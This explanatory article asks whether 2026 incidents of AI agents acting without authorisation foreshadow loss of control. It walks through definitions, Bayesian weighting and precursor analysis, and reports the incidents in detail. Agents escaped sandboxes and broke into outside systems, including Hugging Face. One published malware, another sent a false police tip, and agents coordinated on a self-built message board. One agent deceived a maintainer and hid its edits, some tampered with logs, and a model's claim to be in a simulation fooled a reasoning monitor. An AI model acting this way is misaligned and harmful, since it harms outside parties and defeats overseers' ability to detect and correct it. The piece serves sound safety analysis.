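# Are small incidents of unauthorised AI behaviour an early warning of loss of control?

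## What does it mean to call an AI incident an early warning?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or the means to run code, to pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human supervision. While a chatbot only answers questions, an agent can open files, fill in forms, send messages and hand part of its work to other agents, so its mistakes can directly affect real systems and people. In 2026 agents from several AI developers acted against real computer systems without authorisation. The incidents so far have had limited effects, and all of them have ended. Some researchers regard them as early signs that people could one day lose control of more capable AI, while others regard them as the kind of fault that any new technology produces.

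A small invented case shows what people disagree about. A wholesaler's bookkeeper asks an AI agent to go through the month's supplier invoices and list the unpaid ones, and tells it not to pay anything. The agent has a login to the company's bank account because on other days it prepares payments for her to approve. It draws up the list, then pays four of the invoices, including one from a supplier the company is in dispute with. The next morning she sees the payments on the bank statement, rings the bank and cancels the agent's login. The company spends a fortnight getting £900 back.

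That was not a catastrophe, but an agent with access to money disobeyed a clear instruction, and a person found out only afterwards.

### Permission, access and setting

An action is unauthorised when it falls outside what the responsible people permitted, whatever the system's reason for it. The bookkeeper's agent could pay invoices but had no permission to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish affordances from permissions in their work for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and for goals their makers did not intend. Affordances are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world (here, the bank login), and permissions are its authorisations to use them. An unauthorised action is possible only when a system's affordances exceed its permissions. This may be true from the start, as when a rule is written in the agent's instructions but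 not enforced by the bank's software, or the agent may make it true by getting past a barrier.

An action may need authorisation from people other than the user. If the bookkeeper had told the agent to look through a competitor's accounts, the search would still have lacked the competitor's authorisation. Instructions are also seldom complete. If she had said only "sort out the unpaid invoices", reasonable people could disagree about whether that included paying them.

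Where the agent was running also matters. Customers use a released product with the developer's safeguards in place, such as filters, monitoring and training to refuse certain requests. AI companies also use their own models internally, and outsiders learn about that use mostly from what the companies choose to publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that leading developers increasingly use AI internally to oversee other AI, including for safety evaluations. Released products and internal tools are both deployed systems because people rely on them for real work.

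Tests are different because evaluators sometimes deliberately use a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the safeguards that make it refuse. As Casper and Mindermann explain, the worst behaviour found in a test sets only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and removing the refusals is one way to reduce the underestimate. A bad result from such a test is therefore good evidence about what the model can do without those safeguards, but weaker evidence about the product that customers have. If the test environment isn't fully isolated, though, the agent can reach real systems, and their owners bear the consequences whatever the evaluators intended.

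### Loss of control and its degrees

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that this older wording leaves it unclear whether a loss counts if people could reverse it with enormous effort. The 2026 definition includes such cases. Casper and Mindermann kept the older phrase in July 2026, so the field still has no single definition.

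Under either wording, the bookkeeper never lost control, since a phone call and a cancelled login were enough. Broader definitions might include her case. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and she could not rely on her agent to follow directions. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". Stix and colleagues reject such a broad reading of the European text. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, one with a significant impact on the Union's whole market, and a stray purchase has no such impact. Another reason to reject the broad reading is that if every disobeyed instruction is already loss of control, the definition settles whether small incidents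 foreshadow it without any need for evidence.

Bengio and colleagues write that the severe scenarios would require AI systems to have the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity to do so. These scenarios involve systems that actively undermine control. Bengio and colleagues treat separately the slower process in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they gradually lose control. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, they judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

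To sort small events from large ones, Stix and colleagues drew 40 scenarios of loss of control from 130 works. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate their economic cost. The researchers used that cost as a proxy for severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm) to build a scale with three bands.

| Band | Events it covers | Limits | Concrete scenarios |
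|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain | Losses below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, difficult but possible to contain, potentially at great cost | From there up to existential catastrophe | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe | 4 |

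Stix and colleagues took the lower limit from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, which classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused $1 billion in losses. They adjusted that figure for inflation. They do not count a deviation as loss of control. Their two real examples of deviations, both from 2025, resemble the bookkeeper's trouble. A coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask for consent before irreversible steps. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which summarises the work for policymakers, argues for keeping the bands apart because conflating them risks overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious crises.

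The scale uses one cost figure for both severity and persistence, so it cannot rate an incident high on one and low on the other. If an agent did almost no damage but nobody could locate it or switch it off, its low cost would make it a deviation, even though the difficulty of containing it would justify a more serious category. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave such cases to future research. These may be the most interesting cases for anyone looking for early warnings, because the difficulty of stopping a system is a large part of what separates a nuisance from a loss of control.

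The scale also offers no rule for extrapolating from one band to the next, more serious one. Stix and colleagues say that some deviations may be "canaries in the coal mine" for the more serious bands, but they list as unanswered questions which deviations these are, how far anyone can extrapolate from them and what responses they should trigger.

### Evidence and alarm

Calling an incident an early warning may be a claim about evidence or a claim about politics, and it is easy to confuse the two.

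The evidential claim is that the incident should change an informed person's estimate of later risk. The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the incident is if the worrying hypothesis is true than if it is false. If agents overstep their payment limits about equally often whether the world is heading for loss of control or oversight is keeping pace, the bookkeeper's incident gives her no evidence of which is happening. The claim specifies an informed person because a researcher who fully expected such behaviour has little to revise when it occurs. The incident can also be reassuring, since the bookkeeper noticed within a day and ordinary measures worked.

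Safety engineers have terms for events that may provide this sort of evidence. A precursor is a small event that shares part of its causal path with a large accident. The £900 transfer from the company's account is an example, because the same missing approval step would have allowed a transfer of £900,000. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, because of safeguards or luck.

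The political claim is that the incident will change what decision-makers do. People who write about AI risk call such an incident a warning shot, meaning an event short of catastrophe that makes many decision-makers take the larger risk seriously. Definitions differ on how many people must be persuaded. One strict definition requires that more than half of the relevant people who had been sceptical or dismissive change their minds. By that test, COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for still worse pandemics, even though it killed millions of people. A looser definition requires only that most people come to see a serious problem and that plenty of them start working on it.

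An incident can be one kind of warning without being the other. An internal log showing that an agent concealed an unauthorised action could be strong evidence, but if only a dozen colleagues ever read it, it will not lead to legislation. A fatal self-driving car crash might dominate the news for weeks and feed a campaign about AI in general, yet provide almost no evidence about whether people could lose control of an advanced agent. Publicised incidents can also make people take the risk less seriously. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", where people apply the term loss of control to events that fall well short of it and the public comes to regard the whole risk as speculative. Some schemes, such as the warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), try to define what a sign would mean before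 it appears.

### Why the agent did it

The bookkeeper will want to know why the agent paid, and the answer affects how much she should read into it.

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do when it has the chance. One incident is enough to prove that a system is capable of the behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about propensity, because an agent that oversteps once in ten jobs and an agent that oversteps once in ten thousand can both produce the same incident.

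Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways it can arise. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Second, the system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

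Reward hacking means getting a high score in training or testing in a way the designers did not intend. If the developer had scored the bookkeeping agent by the number of invoices it settled, paying an invoice would have raised its score whether or not anyone had approved the payment. Scheming means secretly pursuing misaligned goals. The agent might have been scheming if it had paid the supplier and left the payment out of its report so that the bookkeeper would not find out, but nothing in the story suggests that it hid the payment.

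Investigators often begin with the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The agent might have written, "The user would surely want these cleared." That is a useful lead, but the written reasoning may not match what drives the behaviour. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is or may be under test, further complicates tests. Casper and Mindermann describe an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 in which the model expressed this recognition so often that Apollo Research concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence of alignment.

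Some faults involve no misalignment. Stix and colleagues call these pure malfunctions. In their example, two older OpenAI language models responded to a question about one very rare string of letters by explaining the word "distribute". A similar malfunction could trigger a payment.

### Three readings of the record

Calling the incidents of 2026 an early warning can mean that they are precursors, and that the same causes can be expected to produce larger losses once agents are more capable and have wider access. Casper and Mindermann come close to this view when they write that AI behaviour which undermines control, and the capabilities behind it, "mark early warnings for loss of control scenarios". They point to experiments on autonomous replication, resistance to shutdown and other separate components of a possible loss of control. In their view, these results are early evidence about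 the components and do not show that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

Other people see these incidents as ordinary engineering failures. In their view, somebody issued a login with too much access, wrote a vague instruction or forgot to watch the logs, and the usual software fixes apply. Casper and Mindermann also lend this view some support when they remark that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, though they are referring to AI incidents in general, including deliberate misuse. A preventable event can also be a precursor, so both readings may be true of the same incident.

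Another position is that the misbehaviour was real but is little evidence about the systems that could cause severe loss of control. Bengio and colleagues say this would require substantially greater capabilities, used in sophisticated ways against oversight. Developers may remove the causes of today's clumsy failures long before such systems exist, in which case the incidents are a poor reason for alarm. A system capable of serious harm might also behave well until it had a good chance of success, so a clean record would offer little reassurance. Bengio and colleagues cite an early version of a leading chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, and say it is unclear whether such cases foreshadow more harmful behaviour that could contribute to loss of control.

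## What have AI systems done without authorisation, and what stopped them?

The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened during tests of how well AI models can attack computers. In these tests, an evaluator gives an agent a hacking exercise on a practice network, with some safeguards switched off. In several cases, agents went beyond the exercise and attacked other people's systems.

The developers and testers wrote most of the record themselves. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July and added a fourth case in a longer assessment (Anthropic, 2026) on 9 September. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026),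 published on 9 October, covers milder cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote *Incident Report* (2026).

| Date (2026) | System | Setting | Unauthorised action | Who noticed, and when | What ended it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Hacking test, internet open by mistake | Broke into an outside party's machine | Anthropic, in August | The run used up its budget | Credentials taken, settings changed, one person's data read |
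| April–July | Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Same | Attacked a real company | Anthropic, 24 July | In the run studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding | Several hundred rows of live data exposed, a user account deleted |
| April–July | Claude Mythos 5 | Same | Published malicious software and entered a security company's database | A software registry, within about an hour; Anthropic, 24 July | The registry removed the software; the run later timed out | Software ran on 15 outside systems |
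| April–July | Anthropic research model | Same | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | Anthropic, 24 July | The model stopped | Files downloaded |
| 26 June–5 July | OpenAI agents | Hacking test on a closed network | Took control of a shared service inside OpenAI | OpenAI, 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI took the service offline | Internal outage |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI agents running two models | Same | Reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | Hugging Face cut off access; many runs had already ended | Private code and data copied, credentials taken |
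| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Automated test on live websites | Sent police a false tip about a homicide | Anthropic, late September | A spam check caught the tip; Anthropic stopped the test | Investigators never received it |
| 25–28 July | Claude Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol in one run | AISI hacking test, internet allowed | 19 actions against real people and organisations | AISI, 28 July | A software maintainer refused the code; AISI stopped all runs | AISI found none |

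### Hacking tests on closed networks

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skill of two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use with safeguards in place, and the other was a research model that only a few employees could use. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. From 8 July agents got past those controls, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

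According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from the first of those processes to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They also stored material in an account at another company, and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. On 13 July they altered a private code repository at Hugging Face and proposed the change for adoption, but it never went into use.

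This case is unusual because so many agents took part. OpenAI had invited two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the automated scorer for their exercises worked. One agent assigned jobs to the others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in these tests never appeared on the board that the investigators studied.

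Each of Anthropic's four cases involved a single agent playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which the player must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, built by an outside partner called Irregular, had left a connection open. Anthropic contrasts this with OpenAI's case, where agents exploited an unknown flaw to get out. In Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI's agents created the gap between what they could reach and what they were permitted to do, whereas for Anthropic's agents the gap existed from the start.

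The owners of the outside systems had not authorised the models' actions. One could argue that the models broke none of Anthropic's rules, because none of the four prompts defined which systems were in scope.

In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, which had a nearly identical name. In July Anthropic called this the most serious impact it had found, because the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the September assessment, Anthropic found that in the most aggressive run the model had downloaded every user's email address and deleted a user account. In all four runs the model acknowledged at some point in its written reasoning that the system was real, but this did not make it stop in any of them.

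Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, after trying and failing to obtain money. The software ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic now believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that deliberately install new software in isolation to inspect it, so the incident was probably less serious than the figure suggests. However, one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

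The other two runs went wrong after the intended target became unreachable. Anthropic's internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours, as scheduled. The model then looked for another target and broke into the systems of an unrelated company. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then gained administrator access to an outside party's machine, took credentials and read one person's personal information.

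### A hacking test with the internet open

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they would work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. Its staff ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent failures.

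In the worst sequence, that agent proposed malicious code for a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent messages to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI writes that it had never before seen an agent aim such deception at real people. In another finding, which resembles the OpenAI case on a much smaller scale, one agent left public offers of collaboration, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

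Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence or coordinate with other agents in the company's own four incidents, but says this assessment leaves out the AISI case. In AISI's test, the same model, Mythos 5, did try to disguise what it had done.

AISI was not the only outside tester to report incidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two testing organisations announced further cases on 4 August. In these cases, which took place in July, OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to compromise outside systems and sometimes succeeded.

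### Web tasks and internal use

All the cases described so far began with an instruction to hack something. The cases that Anthropic disclosed in October are milder, but several arose during tasks that didn't involve hacking. Anthropic sorts them into four kinds: running commands on someone's server through a basic flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and evading the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies.

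ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives examples. Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis when a university's public tool returned an error, and it then ran its calculations on the university's server without permission. An unreleased research model could not open the practice copy of a government form, so it submitted the form on the real agency's website. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to complete a form without sending it, but sent it, expecting another confirmation page first.

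The false police tip also came from Haiku 4.5. The model filled in a form about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description, and left the name and contact fields blank. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model's instructions ruled out creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. Much like the bookkeeper's "sort out the unpaid invoices", the instructions left a gap, but few people would read it as permission to make up a sighting. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* adds that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, none of which were processed.

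The Insider reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged unforeseen interactions between its agents and several government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The research lab Transluce separately recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI.

It is harder to say how much of this happened in real use. Anthropic's October review covered employees' use of Claude as well as evaluations, but the best-documented case, the police tip, came from an automated test. Older examples involve products that customers were using, such as the 2025 database deletion and the unrequested purchase by OpenAI's Operator, both of which Apollo Research classed as deviations. AISI sees no clear indication of activity like its own case outside testing, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its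 four incidents is unlikely when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack.

They may be right, but tests and ordinary work have not had equal scrutiny. Anthropic began its review in July with the transcripts of hacking tests because it expected trouble there. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes extending after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, which suggests that this monitoring had been less complete before. Part of the difference between tests and ordinary work could therefore come from where people have looked.

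### Who noticed, and how late

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem three times before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI traces the problem to 8 May, when an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task it could not complete offline and tried and failed to reach the internet. Within a week, other agents were leaving one another notes in a shared internal service. Around 26 May, agents got online, and an internal team saw both the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

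On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' traffic had caused the service to fail. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted what agents could do there. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents still did not understand the message board's significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board by a different route.

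Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. This is probably the most instructive part of the record on early warnings. The events of May and June were precursors in the safety engineer's sense, because they involved the same shared service and the same kind of improvised communication as the July attack, which happened even though people had noticed the earlier events.

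Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Dubach's personal website, which summarises Hugging Face's report, dates the first recovered action to 9 July and the end of access to 13 July, with more than 17,000 recorded actions in between. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face told law enforcement and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

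OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face almost by chance. Staff were investigating a 19 July alert about a different episode, in which agents were gaining control of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, when they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. On 20 July, a week after shutting the agents out, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

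Anthropic started looking for incidents only because of OpenAI's public disclosure. It began its review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. The earliest dated from April. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything.

That review covered 141,006 runs but missed a break-in from January, because the AI agent Anthropic relied on to search the transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the incident about seven months later, in August, while gathering transcripts for METR. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) dates its disclosure to 9 September. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found nothing else as severe. The October cases are consistent with this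 result, since Anthropic considers them much less serious, but they show how much unauthorised behaviour can fall short of that severity.

AISI was much quicker. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July. Staff were reading the agent's log within minutes. But AISI points out that the alert came from general network monitoring, and that it had no system for monitoring the test as it ran.

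In Philadelphia the delay was nearly twelve weeks. The tip was submitted on 18 July. Anthropic discovered this group of incidents in late September, according to a White House statement quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. ITmedia reports that the company told the police on 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

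Better monitoring might shorten such delays. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors over the old transcripts, those that block actions live reliably caught the behaviour. But a second kind, which reads a model's chain of thought afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which the monitor also treated as true. Anthropic calls this concerning and is trying to make the monitor harder to mislead.

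### What ended them

Neither Anthropic nor its partner stopped any of the seven runs, because neither knew at the time that anything was wrong. PyPI's security system removed the malicious software after about an hour, but the agent carried on and was preparing another package when its session timed out. The January run ended when it reached its limit on tokens, the units of text developers use to measure a model's work. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding.

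Only the internal research model stopped of its own accord. Late in its run it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and ended the attack. In July Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging, because the model was the most recent of the three. Anthropic has since replayed the moment many times, letting the model take up to ten more actions each time, and the model backed off in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. Anthropic notes that the model might still have stopped later if each decision was fairly independent of the last. Even so, the original stop looks more like luck than reliable behaviour.

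In the January run, by contrast, the early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task after losing its target, but the command for doing so failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to give up seven more times. If the command had worked the first time, the break-in probably wouldn't have happened.

In AISI's case, the last defence was people outside the test. The maintainer of the open-source project read the proposed code and rejected it. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI's staff then shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI concedes that several cases were close calls, that the outcome depended on people being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

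It is less clear what stopped the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, but many of the agents were no longer running by then. METR found that a large fraction of the runs in two batches had stopped early on 12 July, and could not establish why. If those runs simply reached a limit, that limit stopped many of the agents before Hugging Face cut off access.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. By 23 July it believed it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but on 29 July it found one more copy running.

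Most of these tests were deliberately run without the developers' usual safeguards, so the fact that those safeguards didn't end any of the incidents isn't evidence that they fail. Anthropic calculates that the filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Both companies were judging their own safeguards against attacks they already understood.

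None of these incidents comes near loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it. No account describes an agent that people could not shut down once they had found it, though OpenAI needed more than a week to find every copy. On Apollo Research's scale, all of them would count as deviations, since no reported losses come anywhere near the upper limit for a deviation. Detection was the weak point, because for days or months at a time nobody in charge knew there was anything to stop. In the meantime, a timer, a budget or a stranger's caution often limited the damage.

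### Gaps in the record

Outsiders have checked only a small part of this. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the review period as 7 to 13 July. METR gives a slightly longer one, starting on 26 June, but almost every transcript it read dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the incidents in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's handling of the affair. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that, except where its report says otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigators stand by their findings but admit they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage developers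 from inviting outside investigators again.

There was far too much raw evidence for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also tampered with the logs. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR assessed, parts of the record of the agent's actions were false, though always on a small scale. Anthropic also used AI models to classify most of its material and could not check all the results by hand.

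Early accounts of incidents have also changed. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

Readers cannot check the October cases independently because Anthropic withholds the organisations' names and much of the detail, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic itself judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". In the statement Ghaffary quotes, a White House unit called the same events "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems.

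Anthropic has given METR, an outside reviewer, access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with the option to extend. AISI also intends to have METR review its case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants such reviews to establish, including which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. METR also wants investigators to find out whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in different circumstances.

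## How much can a small failure say about a large one?

No one has permanently lost control of an AI system, so anyone estimating that risk has to reason from smaller events. Other industries have done this for decades, with mixed results. American nuclear regulators have a method for assigning a number to each small failure. Managers at a Texas oil refinery were reassured by injury figures that had almost nothing to do with the explosion that later killed 15 people.

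### Weighing a single incident

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far an incident's likelihood ratio should move an informed person:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

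Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk of losing control of AI is high. Over the next year several agents act without authorisation, and she judges that such a year was 95% likely if the risk is high. Her new estimate also depends on how likely such a year was if the risk is low. If she puts that at 70%, perhaps because new software with network access usually causes some trouble, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36. Her odds rise from 0.11 to 0.15, and her estimate from 10% to about 13%. If she puts it at 20%, the ratio is 4.75 and her estimate rises to about 35%.

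Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the incidents of 2026, do the arithmetic correctly and still reach very different estimates. Much of their disagreement will be about how often such incidents would happen if oversight were keeping pace.

The weight of the evidence also depends on how she describes it. Suppose agents break into an outside system once in 20,000 runs if oversight is sound and once in 2,000 if it isn't (these figures are invented too). A developer doing 100,000 runs would expect about five break-ins in the first case and 50 in the second. At least one break-in is more than 99% likely either way, so she learns almost nothing from hearing that one has happened. She would learn a great deal from the number of break-ins if she also knew the number of runs. Anthropic and AISI published such totals for some of their hacking tests, but totals for ordinary use are much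 harder to find.

### Counting incidents that share a cause

Now suppose the regulator hears of twenty incidents, each with a ratio of 1.36. If they are independent, she can multiply the ratios to get about 450, which raises her estimate from 10% to 98%.

That would be a serious mistake if all twenty came from one badly configured test environment. Once she knows about the first, the other nineteen are unsurprising whether the wider risk is high or low, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1 and her estimate should stay near 13%. If the twenty incidents had four unrelated causes, her estimate should be about 27%. An incident counts in full only if the earlier incidents would not have helped her predict it under either hypothesis.

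In the 2026 record, this correction applies to AISI's 19 unsanctioned actions, most of which came from a single agent, and to Anthropic's seven runs, all of which depended on an internet connection left open by mistake. Anthropic's runs aren't complete duplicates, because the open connection explains how the agents could reach outsiders but not what they did after reaching them. Similar behaviour in another company's models, under another organisation's test, adds more evidence than another run of the same exercise. Even then, the developers may have trained their models in similar ways, in which case the two results wouldn't be fully independent.

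### From precursor to accident

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, while the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. The operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water, but after about 20 minutes they understood the fault and closed a second valve to stop the leak. Eighteen months later a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor from the same manufacturer was running at almost full power. The operators also cut back the cooling water, but they took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half of the core melted. After the Ohio event, an engineer at the manufacturer had pressed for a warning to other plants, but no such warning had reached Three Mile Island.

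The Ohio event was useful evidence because the same sequence, under harsher conditions, produced the accident. The amount of harm an event causes is a much poorer guide. *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023) lists past events that campaigners used to argue that a technology was dangerous. It rates Three Mile Island as highly relevant to the risks of nuclear power, even though the harm was too small to measure. Mad cow disease did far more harm, and opposition to genetically modified food rose sharply in many European countries afterwards, but the paper rates the disease's relevance to genetically modified food as low.

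Precursor analysis turns this idea into a calculation:

accident frequency = precursor frequency × chance that all the remaining barriers fail

Suppose that agents get out of a closed test environment ten times a year, and that three barriers stand between an escape and a serious accident. The developer's monitoring misses one escape in 10, the defences of outside organisations fail one time in 20, and attempts to shut the agent down fail one time in 50. If these failures are unrelated, all three will happen in one escape in 10,000, so ten escapes a year would lead to a serious accident about once in 1,000 years.

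However, barriers often share a weakness. For example, the agents that monitoring misses may be the ones that have gained administrator access, which also helps them resist shutdown. Each barrier's own failure rate would be the same as if the barriers failed independently, but accidents would be much more frequent.

| How the failures coincide | Chance that all three barriers fail | Serious accidents |
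|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to one another | 1 in 10,000 | One in 1,000 years |
| Shutdown fails only when monitoring has failed too; outside defences are unrelated | 1 in 1,000 | One in 100 years |
| Whenever shutdown fails, both other barriers have failed too | 1 in 50 | One in 5 years |

Multiplying the separate failure rates would understate the risk in the last row by a factor of 200. Engineers call it common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards, and a small incident shows how this could happen with AI. Mythos 5's false claim to be in a simulation misled one of Anthropic's monitors, and may have weakened both the model's restraint and the check on it.

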